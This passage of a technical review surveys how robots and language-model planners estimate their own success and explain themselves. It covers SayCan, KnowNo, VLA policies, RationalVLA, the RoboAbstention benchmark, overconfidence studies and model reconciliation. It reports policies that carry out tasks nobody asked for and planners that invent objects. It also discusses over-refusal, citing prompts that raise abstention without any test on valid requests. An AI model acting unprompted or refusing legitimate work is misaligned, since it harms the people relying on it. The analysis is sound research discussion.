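Unlike a bare success rate, this method could help a robot explain why its estimate has dropped. If the cause is a failed colour check, the robot could say, "I'll probably run out of time, because the camera isn't showing the colours I expect," and someone could adjust the lights. Cao and colleagues leave such explanations to future work.

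In the maze study, the self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot relies on too many assumptions for anyone to list, and that checking them all could take more computation than the task itself. They also note that a broken assumption doesn't always cause failure. Cao and colleagues found that the sensor checks alone did nearly as well as the full set, which partly answers the first objection. Comparing the readings with past attempts addresses the second, because a broken assumption that did no harm in training will not lower the estimate much.

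### A good estimate and a good report

A robot can describe a good estimate badly. If the office robot estimates its chance of success at 0.6 and says "I should be able to get it", a listener may think success is nearly certain. A robot can also state a wrong estimate clearly. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, therefore proposes separate measures for the robot's estimate, its message, the person's understanding of that message, and the robot's perception of the person's response.

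One way to evaluate a robot's estimates is to compare them with what happened, for example by comparing predicted completion times with actual ones. Another useful measure is how performance on accepted tasks changes as the robot turns more tasks down. The calibrated robot in the earlier table succeeds 75% of the time if it accepts every delivery and 90% of the time if it accepts only those it rates at 0.9. Whether the improvement is worth turning down half the deliveries depends on how serious a failed delivery is.

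Measures of the message include how detailed it is, how long it takes to deliver and whether it mentions alternatives or relevant objects nearby. The main measure of the person's understanding is whether they noticed the message, grasped its meaning and can now predict what the robot will do. In one of Norton and colleagues' examples, a robot says that it is unlikely to pick up a bin without dropping it. The person asks why, because the message gives an estimate, which may be accurate, but not the reason for it.

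A fuller message might resemble the sample report in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), which gives a robot's estimated success rate for putting a drink can in a basket, how it is likely to fail, and its record of 7 successes in 10 attempts on a similar task. Giving the counts as well as the percentage shows the reader how little evidence there is.

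### Old records and missing conditions

A robot that estimates its chance of success from its results in simulation can be overconfident. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot arm attempted eight household-style tasks, such as opening a drawer and nesting cups, using programs developed in a simulated copy of each scene. It succeeded in 62 of 80 real trials (77.5%), compared with 90% in simulation. The study did not test the robot's ability to assess itself.

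A record of real attempts can be out of date. The system in *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) writes and revises its own control programs while a robot practises. Its recorded success rates ranged from about 92% to 100% on the seven tasks it learned to do without further help from a language model. These rates combine attempts by successive versions of each program, so they don't show how reliable the final version is. The same problem affects any robot that counts its successes. If an engineer updates the office robot's grasping software, its 25 recorded grasps no longer show how reliably it can grasp a book.

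The most serious weakness, which all these methods share, is that they can't lower the estimate when a condition that nobody modelled makes failure more likely. Suppose that finding and grasping a book each succeed 90% of the time in good light and 50% of the time in poor light, and that the robot made half of its past attempts at each step in good light and half in poor light. If light isn't among the preconditions, the robot will use its average success rate of 0.70 for each step and estimate its chance of doing both at 0.49. Its true chance is 0.81 in good light and 0.25 in poor light. Repeated simulation doesn't help, because it draws on the same averages.

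Frasca and Scheutz acknowledge the problem in the caddy example. If a lowered arm made it harder for the robot to drive, but the programmer hadn't listed a raised arm as a condition for driving, the robot would have no way to know this. Surprise detection works only for the quantities the robot monitors, so a robot that counts craters and dust zones may not detect a failing battery. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence includes a factor for whether the robot's model matches reality, but it is one of the three factors without a working formula.

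Progress checkers partly solve this problem, because they can show that something is wrong without identifying it. In one of Cao and colleagues' mazes, new walls appeared and the robot began to bump into them. No alignment checker covered collisions, and the estimate based on those checkers took several steps to respond. A simple count of collisions immediately lowered the estimate based on progress checkers. Before the robot sets out, however, it has no progress to measure. It can at most say which conditions its estimate takes into account, so that someone who knows the lights are out in the library can allow for that.

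## Whether robots run by neural networks recognise what they cannot do

Most of the methods described so far depend on explicit plans, in which each action has a name and conditions that a program can check. Many recent robots have no such plans. In some, a trained network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In others, a vision-language model uses images of the scene to write a plan in ordinary English. These networks have no list of the robot's limits, so any ability to recognise those limits has to come from training or an added check.

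### SayCan and KnowNo

Two earlier designs added such a check to a language model. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan, a Google system for a robot with a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. Given an instruction *i* and a situation *s*, SayCan chooses the skill *k* with the highest value of

*p*(*k* is a useful next step | *i*) × *p*(*k* succeeds | *s*)

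The language model supplies the first factor. A network trained on many attempts at each skill supplies the second by estimating from the camera image whether the skill would work now.

Suppose someone asks the office robot, which is still in its room, for a book from the library. The language model might rate "pick up the book" at 0.6 and "go to the library" at 0.3. No book is in view, so the estimated chance of success is only 0.05 for picking one up, compared with 0.9 for going to the library. Multiplying each rating by the chance of success gives 0.03 for picking up the book and 0.27 for going to the library, so the robot sets off for the library.

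In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74%. Without the success estimates, it chose a suitable plan for only 67%. However, the product ranked the skills without setting a minimum, so the robot would attempt the best skill even if it scored 0.02. SayCan could therefore avoid a hopeless step but could not report that the whole request was hopeless. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, fed the result of each skill back to the language model so that it could change the plan after a failure.

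Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask for Help*, worked on ambiguous instructions. In one of their examples, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, decides when to ask by using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one:

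1. Collect *N* example situations in which the right next step is known. For each one, the language model rates several options with probabilities.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability of the right option. A high score means that the model was far off.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Call it *q*.
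4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option rated at 0.25 or more. If the metal bowl is rated 0.45 and the plastic one 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks which bowl the person means. If the ratings are 0.10 and 0.85, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

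The right option will be in the set at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident model gets higher scores in step 2 and therefore larger sets in step 4. The guarantee requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the examples, so it may fail if the robot moves to a different building. It also covers only the choice of what to do, so KnowNo can establish which bowl the person wants without establishing that the arm can lift it.

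### How a VLA learns to move

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually have no separate check of either kind. Engineers typically start with a vision-language model and train it on demonstrations, often recorded by a person steering a robot arm through a task. At each moment, a demonstration contains what the robot sensed (*o*), the instruction (*l*) and the movement the robot made (*a*). Training makes the demonstrated movements as probable as possible, which in the simplest version means minimising

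−Σ log π(*a* | *o*, *l*)

over all the recorded moments, where π is the policy. This is called behaviour cloning. Many VLAs predict a short sequence of movements at a time, known as an action chunk.

Every term in this sum pairs an input with a demonstrated movement. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed it, so the data contain no example in which the right response is to wait. Some engineers also delete the moments when the robot is standing still, because a policy that imitates pauses can freeze halfway through a task. This removes the last examples of holding still.

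The standard test has the same gap because it measures how often the robot completes the task it was given. A robot given an impossible instruction scores zero whether it stays still or does something else.

### What six policies did without an instruction

A working robot will often receive bad input. Its speech recogniser may drop a sentence, it may pick up a remark from a nearby conversation, or someone may ask for an object that isn't there. Jang and colleagues tested how six trained policies respond to such input in a simulated kitchen from LIBERO, a standard collection of robot tasks. The kitchen has ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a wine bottle on a rack.

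Each policy ran from the same 200 starting positions under different instructions, with the scene and the policy's random seeds kept the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the instruction. A robot counted as not having started only if it completed nothing, touched nothing and moved its arm less than 5 cm.

With an empty instruction, all six policies started moving in every episode. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes:

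| Policy | Completed the task it was given | Completed some task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, trained further by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA's gripper went to the stove and touched it in 198 of its 200 episodes, so its low figure doesn't mean that it was waiting. The other policies tended to repeat one or two tasks. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 episodes, and the GR00T version that Jang and colleagues trained turned on the stove in 45. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" produced much the same behaviour, although "do something" usually led SmolVLA to move its arm without touching anything.

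Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T versions instructions that nobody could carry out in this kitchen, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot started moving in all 400 episodes, and it completed another task in 61.0% of them with one version and 73.0% with the other. The instruction still affected which task the robot did. When the instruction was for a different task that was possible, the two versions completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes.

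This is a serious problem for explainable agency. A robot asked to paint the cabinet may pick up a wine bottle instead. It can't explain that it is unable to paint, because no part of its policy appears to check whether the instruction is possible.

The results come from one simulated layout, and only the two GR00T versions were asked to perform the impossible actions. The policies had also learned from LIBERO demonstrations, in which the robot always did one of a few tasks in this kitchen. A policy with more varied training might be less likely to fall back on a familiar task, but it would still lack examples of waiting unless someone added them.

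### Three attempts to keep the arm still

An obvious safeguard is to block all movement until an instruction arrives. This keeps the robot still when it has no instruction, but it does not block movement in response to "do something", "xxx" or a request to eat the cheese. Jang and colleagues therefore tried three other remedies.

The simplest method was to begin each instruction with a sentence telling the robot to stay still unless it had a task. This failed to keep the arm still with all six policies. With three of them it increased the number of unrequested tasks, and it reduced SmolVLA's success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently treated the sentence as part of the description of a task. A chatbot would probably have understood the condition, but these networks had learned to connect instructions with movements, and no demonstration had taught them to wait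 for a task.

Another remedy was a gate outside the policy. Before the robot moves, the policy generates two action chunks for the same camera image, one for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction. If the average distance *d* between them is larger than a threshold τ, the gate treats the instruction as having affected the planned actions and lets the robot proceed. Otherwise the arm stays still for the whole episode. To set τ, Jang and colleagues repeated the same instruction with different random seeds and chose a value larger than 95% of the differences that arose by chance.

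For the GR00T version they had trained, τ was about 1.2. The median distance was 0.2 for "do something" and 2.7 for real instructions, so the gate separated them almost perfectly. The gate worked on five of the six policies, keeping the arm still in at least 96% of episodes without a proper task and wrongly blocking at most 5% of real instructions. On the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22.0% of real instructions and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes.

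Most of the blocked instructions were for three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often did unprompted. This is probably a weakness of the method itself, because an instruction to do what the robot would have done anyway barely changes its movement, so the gate blocks it as meaningless. Jang and colleagues list no runs that tested the gate with an impossible instruction. "Eat the cream cheese" might well get through, since the gate checks only whether the words change the robot's first movements.

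The most direct remedy was to add the missing examples to the training data. Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T three times, with different random seeds. In about 15% of the samples, they replaced the instruction with nothing, an irrelevant sentence or random letters, and the movement with holding still. In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", the resulting policies never completed a task and almost never touched anything. Their success rate on real instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%.

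However, the arm often drifted as small movements added up over an episode. Depending on the input, one of the three policies kept the arm within 5 cm in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, while another did so in only 1.0% to 57.0%. A slow drift of a few centimetres is much less worrying than turning on a stove without being asked, but it could still startle somebody working next to the arm.

The more important failure involved instructions that named missing objects, such as a request to pick up a banana when there was none. All three policies started acting every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about the same as without the extra training. They had learned to recognise meaningless instructions by their wording, but a request for a missing banana is worded like any other instruction, and only the camera image shows that the banana isn't there.

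Jang and colleagues conclude that, for every input, the model that moves the robot should itself produce a statement of what it is about to do and whether to start, and that the movement should follow from that statement. They have not built such a model, and someone would also have to verify that the movement depended on the statement.

### Training a robot to refuse

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained on instructions that are well formed but wrong for the scene. It built 14,412 defective instructions from CALVIN, a simulated desk with coloured blocks, a drawer and a light. A program made most of them by swapping a word in a valid instruction, so that "go push the blue block" became "go push the orange block" in a scene with no orange block. Other swaps changed the shape, the object or the action, for example by asking the robot to tie a block. GPT-4o wrote others that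 were dangerous or nonsensical.

The robot combines a vision-language model, which processes the instruction and the scene, with a smaller policy that moves the arm. The vision-language model learns to end its reply with one of two markers, meaning "act" or "reject". After "act", the policy receives the model's internal representation of that marker in place of the instruction, and this steers the movement. After "reject", the policy receives only zeros and the arm stops.

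Song and colleagues train both parts together on a mixture of 70% ordinary and 30% defective examples, by minimising

*L* = *L*(movement) + 100 *L*(text) + *L*(alignment)

The first term measures errors in the arm's movement. The second measures errors in the reply, including the choice of marker, and has a large weight because the markers are new to the language model and need a lot of training. The third keeps the representation of "act" close to that of a plain description of the task.

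In each test, the robot receives one defective instruction and then five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The score counts only the valid tasks, but acting on the defective instruction may lower it by disturbing the scene, for instance if the robot puts away a block it needs for the next task. RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 of the five tasks. The best alternative, in which GPT-4o screened the instructions for a separate policy, completed 1.30.

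Most of this advantage has little to do with refusing. Song and colleagues also ran the five tasks without a defective instruction first, and RationalVLA completed 2.48 of them on average, compared with 1.42 for the separate policy. The defective instruction lowered RationalVLA's score by about 9% and the score of the combination with GPT-4o by about 8% (assuming that GPT-4o never blocked a valid task). Without screening, the separate policy's score fell by 38%, so screening clearly helps. RationalVLA is much better than the separate policy at understanding unfamiliar wording, but these results don't show that it is better than GPT-4o at screening.

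The same is true of the trials on a real arm. After a defective instruction, RationalVLA completed the next task in 80.0% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the combination with GPT-4o. But the combination completed only 16.7% of separate tasks with no defective instruction, because its policy could not follow wording such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" (a request to lift the watermelon). One defective instruction resembled the office robot's problem because it named a watermelon out of the arm's reach. RationalVLA completed the task after it 90% of the time, which is encouraging, but this score doesn't directly measure how often it refused to reach for the watermelon.

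Learning to refuse did not make the robot worse at ordinary tasks. On valid instructions in familiar wording, RationalVLA completed 3.53 tasks on average, compared with 3.35 for its policy alone. It could hardly have scored this well if it had often refused valid instructions.

The refusal explains little, though. In the sample training dialogue, the assistant apologises and repeats the task it can't do but gives no reason, so a listener could not tell whether the block was missing, out of reach or too dangerous to touch.

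### Whether the planner declines

In many robots, a vision-language model plans the task and other software, called the policy, moves the arm. The planner could stop a bad instruction before it reaches the policy. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether current models do this. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 6,069 instructions for 1,250 images from robotics datasets. The robot should abstain on every instruction, either by declining or by asking a question.

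To build the benchmark, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each image with their size, state and location. They then used fixed rules to find possible problems, such as an object too large for a container, and templates to turn these into instructions. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in 97.5% of 200 samples.

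The table gives the eight categories with the average abstention rate of the six main models, calculated from the published counts:

| Category | Example | Instructions | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Hand over a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% |
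| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Unclear intent | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6% |
| Physical impossibility | Put the keyboard inside the cup | 50 | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous object | Move the wooden block, when there are several | 420 | 2.6% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4% and GPT-5.4 on 12.9%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for planning robot tasks, abstained on 16.5%. All of them had their worst or nearly their worst results on ambiguous objects, the problem KnowNo had addressed three years earlier. When there were several blocks, the models usually picked one.

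Some failures are less serious than they sound. According to the prompt, the robot can move around, so going to look for a missing object may be sensible, and trying to turn off a monitor that is already off might do no harm. Claude's descriptions could also be wrong, so some of the instructions may have been valid. But many of the responses are hard to defend. In 188 cases, GPT-5.4's plan was to squeeze or lift an object to find out something that the robot had no sensor for, and in 430, the plan used an object that GPT-5.4 had made up.

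The standard prompt told the models to describe what they would do to complete the task, and it didn't mention declining. Yeke and colleagues tried two changes, a written policy on when to abstain and a set of worked examples, on 1,000 of the instructions. Together they raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. If these gains are genuine, the models could already recognise most of the problems but didn't check for them under the standard prompt.

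The test cannot settle this. The written policy covers the benchmark's own categories almost one by one, and the examples include one from each, so the models were told what kinds of defect to expect. RoboAbstention also contains no valid instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues report no test of whether the new prompts led models to refuse valid requests.

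This matters because most instructions people give a robot are probably valid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 instructions are defective, and the improved prompt catches 47 of them but also makes the robot refuse 10% of the valid ones. The robot would then refuse 95 valid instructions, about twice the number of defective ones it caught, and people would soon learn to ignore its objections. The 10% is only an illustration, but without measuring the actual rate, nobody can tell whether the prompt makes the robot more useful.

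These scores date from May 2026. Newer models may do better, but the results give little reason to expect that general progress will be enough. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 all scored between 12% and 15%, and raising GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from none to high lowered its score from 14.2% to 9.8%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps a model find a workaround for a task it should have declined.

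### Predicting failure at a sensible task

A robot may fail at an instruction that is clear and possible. For example, an instruction to fetch a glossy book from a low shelf has none of the eight defects in RoboAbstention. To warn someone that the robot might fail, a planner would have to predict its own performance. Much of the evidence on whether language models can do this comes from programming, where automatic tests show whether the model succeeded.

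Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Larger and newer models were not generally better at telling them apart, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

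Another experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that it had a 50% chance of solving. It earned a dollar for a success, lost a dollar for a failure, and could decline any offer. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and made almost no profit.

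The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor choices came from inaccurate estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved mainly by becoming more cautious in general, and hardly got better at telling which tasks it could do. A robot that became more cautious in this way would turn down more of the tasks it would have failed, but also many it could have done.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used longer tasks that required changes to several files. For each of 100 tasks, one agent did the work and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It made this estimate before the work began, after seeing the finished code, and after being told to look for bugs in it:

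| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents tell good solutions from bad ones. If anything, they did slightly better before seeing it, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the agents. Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered them equally for good and bad solutions.

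A statistical correction fitted to past results improved GPT's calibration much more than searching for bugs did. Like KnowNo's threshold, such a correction compensates for a model's consistent overconfidence, but it can't help the model distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete.

The two studies found opposite changes in confidence during a task. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked through longer tasks, including tasks they went on to fail. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the estimated chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The studies used different models, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another agent to review it. Neither change was a good warning of failure. Kaddour and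 colleagues found that estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

### Training the overconfidence away

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train a model to give better estimates. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards, and its main tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home that exists only as text. At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, Hathidara scored each of these statements with

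reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rule gives the highest average reward to an honest estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.2, a model that always says 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, one that says 0.5 earns 0.75, and one that says 0.9 earns 0.35.

Training reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this came from learning that success was rare. The average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. (The success rate per attempt was about 20%, but failed attempts went on for longer and so contributed more steps.)

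The model also became somewhat better at identifying promising attempts. Of the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% afterwards, while its ability to do the chores stayed the same. It got better at recognising from the first step which chores it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt at a chore from a bad one. In a second text environment, there was some sign that it could tell good attempts from bad ones early on.

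For someone deciding whether to send a robot on an errand, it is more useful that the robot knows which tasks it tends to fail than that it can recognise a bad attempt. The second ability matters once the robot has started the errand and has to decide whether to continue, stop or call for help.

### From software to robots

Some of this probably carries over to robots. Robot planners often use the same kinds of model as programming agents, and a model that overestimates its code may well overestimate its plans. The remedies could carry over too, because a robot has a record of how its recent attempts ended. An engineer could give the planner that record, as in the job-offer experiment, or use it to correct the planner's estimates.

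The error may differ in size for robots, and perhaps even in direction. When Jones and colleagues described six small robots to vision-language models, the models underestimated what the robots could do. A programming agent also estimates work that its own model will do, whereas a robot's planner often has to predict how a separate policy and a physical arm will perform. Whether the gripper will hold a glossy book depends on friction and on the policy's training, and the planner may have no information about either. Records of 25 attempts would be a much better basis for the prediction than the planner's general knowledge of books and grippers.

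Feedback is also harder to get. Programming tests run automatically, but a robot needs a sensor or a person to confirm that the right book arrived undamaged. Training in Hathidara's main experiments took 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each, or 2,880 attempts for each version of the reward. At five minutes per attempt, a robot would need ten days without a break, and someone would have to reshelve the books after each attempt. Simulation would be faster, but the robot might become overconfident about what its real arm can do.

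## How a robot builds an answer and fits it to the listener

Once the office robot works out that it can't bring the book, it has to choose what to say. Its program may store the height of every shelf, the reach of its arm, the route it planned and the options it rejected. A colleague standing next to the shelf needs only one sentence, but someone phoning from another building may also need to be told that the book is on the top shelf.

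Sridharan and Meadows, who built the simulated robot that learned why it couldn't open some doors, let the listener adjust the levels of detail in the robot's explanations. Researchers who work on model reconciliation start with what the listener believes and look for the facts that would correct it.

### Five principles and three axes

Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose five principles for robots that explain themselves:

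- An explanation gives information relevant to the question, at a suitable level of abstraction.
- While it works, the robot can describe its decisions, its reasons, its beliefs and the experiences behind those beliefs.
- As little of the explanation software as possible is specific to one task or place.
- The robot takes account of what the listener understands and how they respond.
- The robot can withdraw a belief when an observation contradicts it.

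The last principle affects what the robot can say about its own mistakes. In one example, a robot assumes that an encyclopedia is in the library, later sees it in the study, and concludes that it was in the study all along. If asked why it believes this, the robot can report the original assumption, the observation and the correction. Giving this report requires the kind of episodic memory that Langley and colleagues called for.

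Every explanation then has a position on three axes:

- **Abstraction** is the level at which the robot describes the world. The coarse description contains rooms and whole objects. The fine one contains cells within rooms and parts of objects, such as the handle of a cup.
- **Specificity** is what the robot focuses on. To explain why it took the longer of two corridors, it might mention only that the shorter one was crowded. It might also mention its battery, its ability to move safely and the need to finish its other tasks.
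- **Verbosity** is how fully it answers. It might describe only the last action of a plan, or every action, or every action with its preconditions and effects.

The robot already needs both descriptions of the world for its work. It plans with the coarse one, then works out each step in the fine one, considering only the rooms and objects that the step involves. Sridharan and Meadows's software raises or lowers specificity and verbosity together when a listener asks for more or less detail, so in practice the listener can't ask for a full account of one consideration.

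### From "why" to a sentence

In their main example, a simulated robot has taken a large robotics book from a study to an engineer in the office. Someone asks why it moved to cell c4 of the study. The robot answers in six steps:

1. **Parse the question.** The software tags the parts of speech and matches the words to a fixed vocabulary, in which a "huge software manual" is a large book. Here it picks out "why", the action of moving and the cell.
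2. **Choose a position on each axis.** The robot keeps the settings from the last exchange unless the wording calls for a change. Cells exist only in the fine description, so it uses that one.
3. **Decide what to describe.** "Why" calls for a justification. "What did you do at step 3?" would call only for the action recorded at that step.
4. **Find the relevant facts.** The robot computes what it believed before the move and what it believed afterwards, and relates the differences to its goal. Before the move it was in another cell. Afterwards it was in the cell with the table, where it could pick up the book that the engineer needed.
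5. **Put the facts into words.** Templates turn the facts into sentences, and the robot chooses how to refer to each object. It replies, "I had to retrieve the large robotics book from the table," and adds that the table is in cell c4.
6. **Use the response.** If the listener wants more or less detail, the robot returns to step 2.

(Sridharan and Meadows print the question and the reply. The beliefs in step 4 follow from their rules.)

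The answer comes from the knowledge the robot plans with, so it is likely to be faithful. However, comparing beliefs before and after an action only shows what the action made possible, not why the robot chose it over another action with the same result. For example, a robot that took a long detour to cell c4 could give the same reply as one that went straight there.

### Asking for more detail, or less

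When someone asks the delivery robot to describe what it did, it lists its main actions. It moved to the study, put down a small programming book, picked up the robotics book, moved to the office and gave the book to the engineer. If the listener asks for more detail, the robot switches to the fine description. It then lists the cells it passed through, mentions that the robotics book has a soft cover and reports that it picked the book up by the spine. (One sentence in the paper has a request for detail select the *coarser* description, but the examples use the finer one.)

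When a listener asks for brevity, the robot changes its explanation along the other two axes. A second simulated robot bakes biscuits, and its first account gives the colour and size of every bowl. When the listener asks for a concise and relevant description, the robot lists nearly the same actions but calls the bowls "bowl5" and "mixing_bowl1". When the listener asks again, the robot says in one sentence that it mixed the flour, butter, sugar, cocoa and cornflakes, and no longer mentions opening the oven.

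The first shorter version is arguably worse than the original. Someone in the kitchen can see which bowl is yellow but can't tell which one is bowl5. The second is much closer to what a cook would say, because it groups the small actions by what they achieved.

The baking robot can also report limits it has learned. When someone asks about chopping, it replies that it has to hold a knife, that the ingredient must be in front of it, and that chopping sometimes fails if the ingredient isn't butter.

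Sridharan and Meadows ran 10,000 simulated trials in the delivery setting, with different starting situations, goals and questions. Every trial produced a "reasonably accurate" explanation, meaning one that included most of the objects and attributes in a reference explanation. The program computed the reference separately, using complete knowledge of the world. This standard is lenient because an explanation of the failed parcel delivery could include most of the right objects, such as the parcel, the hall and the lab, but leave out the lock.

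They also measured how long the robot took to construct an explanation, not counting planning or movement:

| Level of detail | Rooms with 4 cells | Rooms with 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.00014 | 0.00041 |
| Medium | 0.00025 | 0.0154 |
| High | 0.0027 | 0.232 |

The paper gives no unit for its figures. If they are in seconds, even the slowest explanation took about a quarter of a second, which is fast enough for conversation. But a highly detailed explanation took about 19 times as long as a brief one in the small rooms and more than 500 times as long in the large ones.

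Sridharan and Meadows left studies with human users for later, so it's unknown whether people understand the robot better when it adjusts its answers in this way. The settings control only the amount and kind of information, so a listener who asks for a short answer may get one that contains only things they already knew.

### Correcting the listener's picture of the task

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call a robot's explanation of its plan a "soliloquy" if it draws only on the robot's own knowledge. Such an explanation may suit an engineer who knows the robot well. Most people have a mental model that differs from the robot's, so the best available plan may look foolish to them. The robot could follow the plan they expect, but that plan may be worse or even impossible. If it keeps its own plan, it has to correct their mental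 model.

For this purpose, a model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. Let *M_R* be the robot's model, *M_H* the listener's model and π the robot's plan. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of π according to a model *M*, and is infinite if π wouldn't work. *C\**(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation is necessary when

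*C*(π, *M_R*) = *C\**(*M_R*)  but  *C*(π, *M_H*) > *C\**(*M_H*)

In other words, the plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the listener's. The robot then looks for a set of corrections *E*, each of which replaces something in the listener's model with what the robot's model contains. The explanation is complete if

*C*(π, *M_H* + *E*) = *C\**(*M_H* + *E*)

where *M_H* + *E* is the listener's model after the corrections. The robot gives the smallest complete explanation, so it may leave many other differences uncorrected.

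Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block to another place, Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive, and put the block down. The listener thinks Fetch could just pick up the block, drive, and put it down.

The two models differ in three facts. Driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. (The robot can lower its torso separately as well, by crouching.) If each action costs the same, the eight possible explanations have these results:

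| What the robot tells the listener | Shortest plan in the listener's corrected model | How the robot's plan then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 actions | One action too long |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | 4 actions | Best |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | 4 actions, with a crouch and no tuck | Unworkable |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 actions | One action too long |
| Driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 actions, with a tuck and a crouch | Unworkable |
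| Driving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | 4 actions | Best |
| Driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso | 4 actions | Tied for best |
| All three facts | 4 actions | Best |

The smallest complete explanation is therefore a single fact: "I have to tuck in my arm before I drive."

To find it, the program searches through possible models, starting with the listener's model and making one correction at a time. It tries all single corrections before any pairs. After each change, it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is now the best. It gives priority to corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the listener would expect, because others are less likely to matter.

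The short explanation may stop being enough if the listener later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. The robot's plan will then look unworkable, because the listener doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which must remain complete whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model. In this example, the robot would have to say both that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. This kind probably suits a colleague who works with the robot every day, and the one-fact version a visitor.

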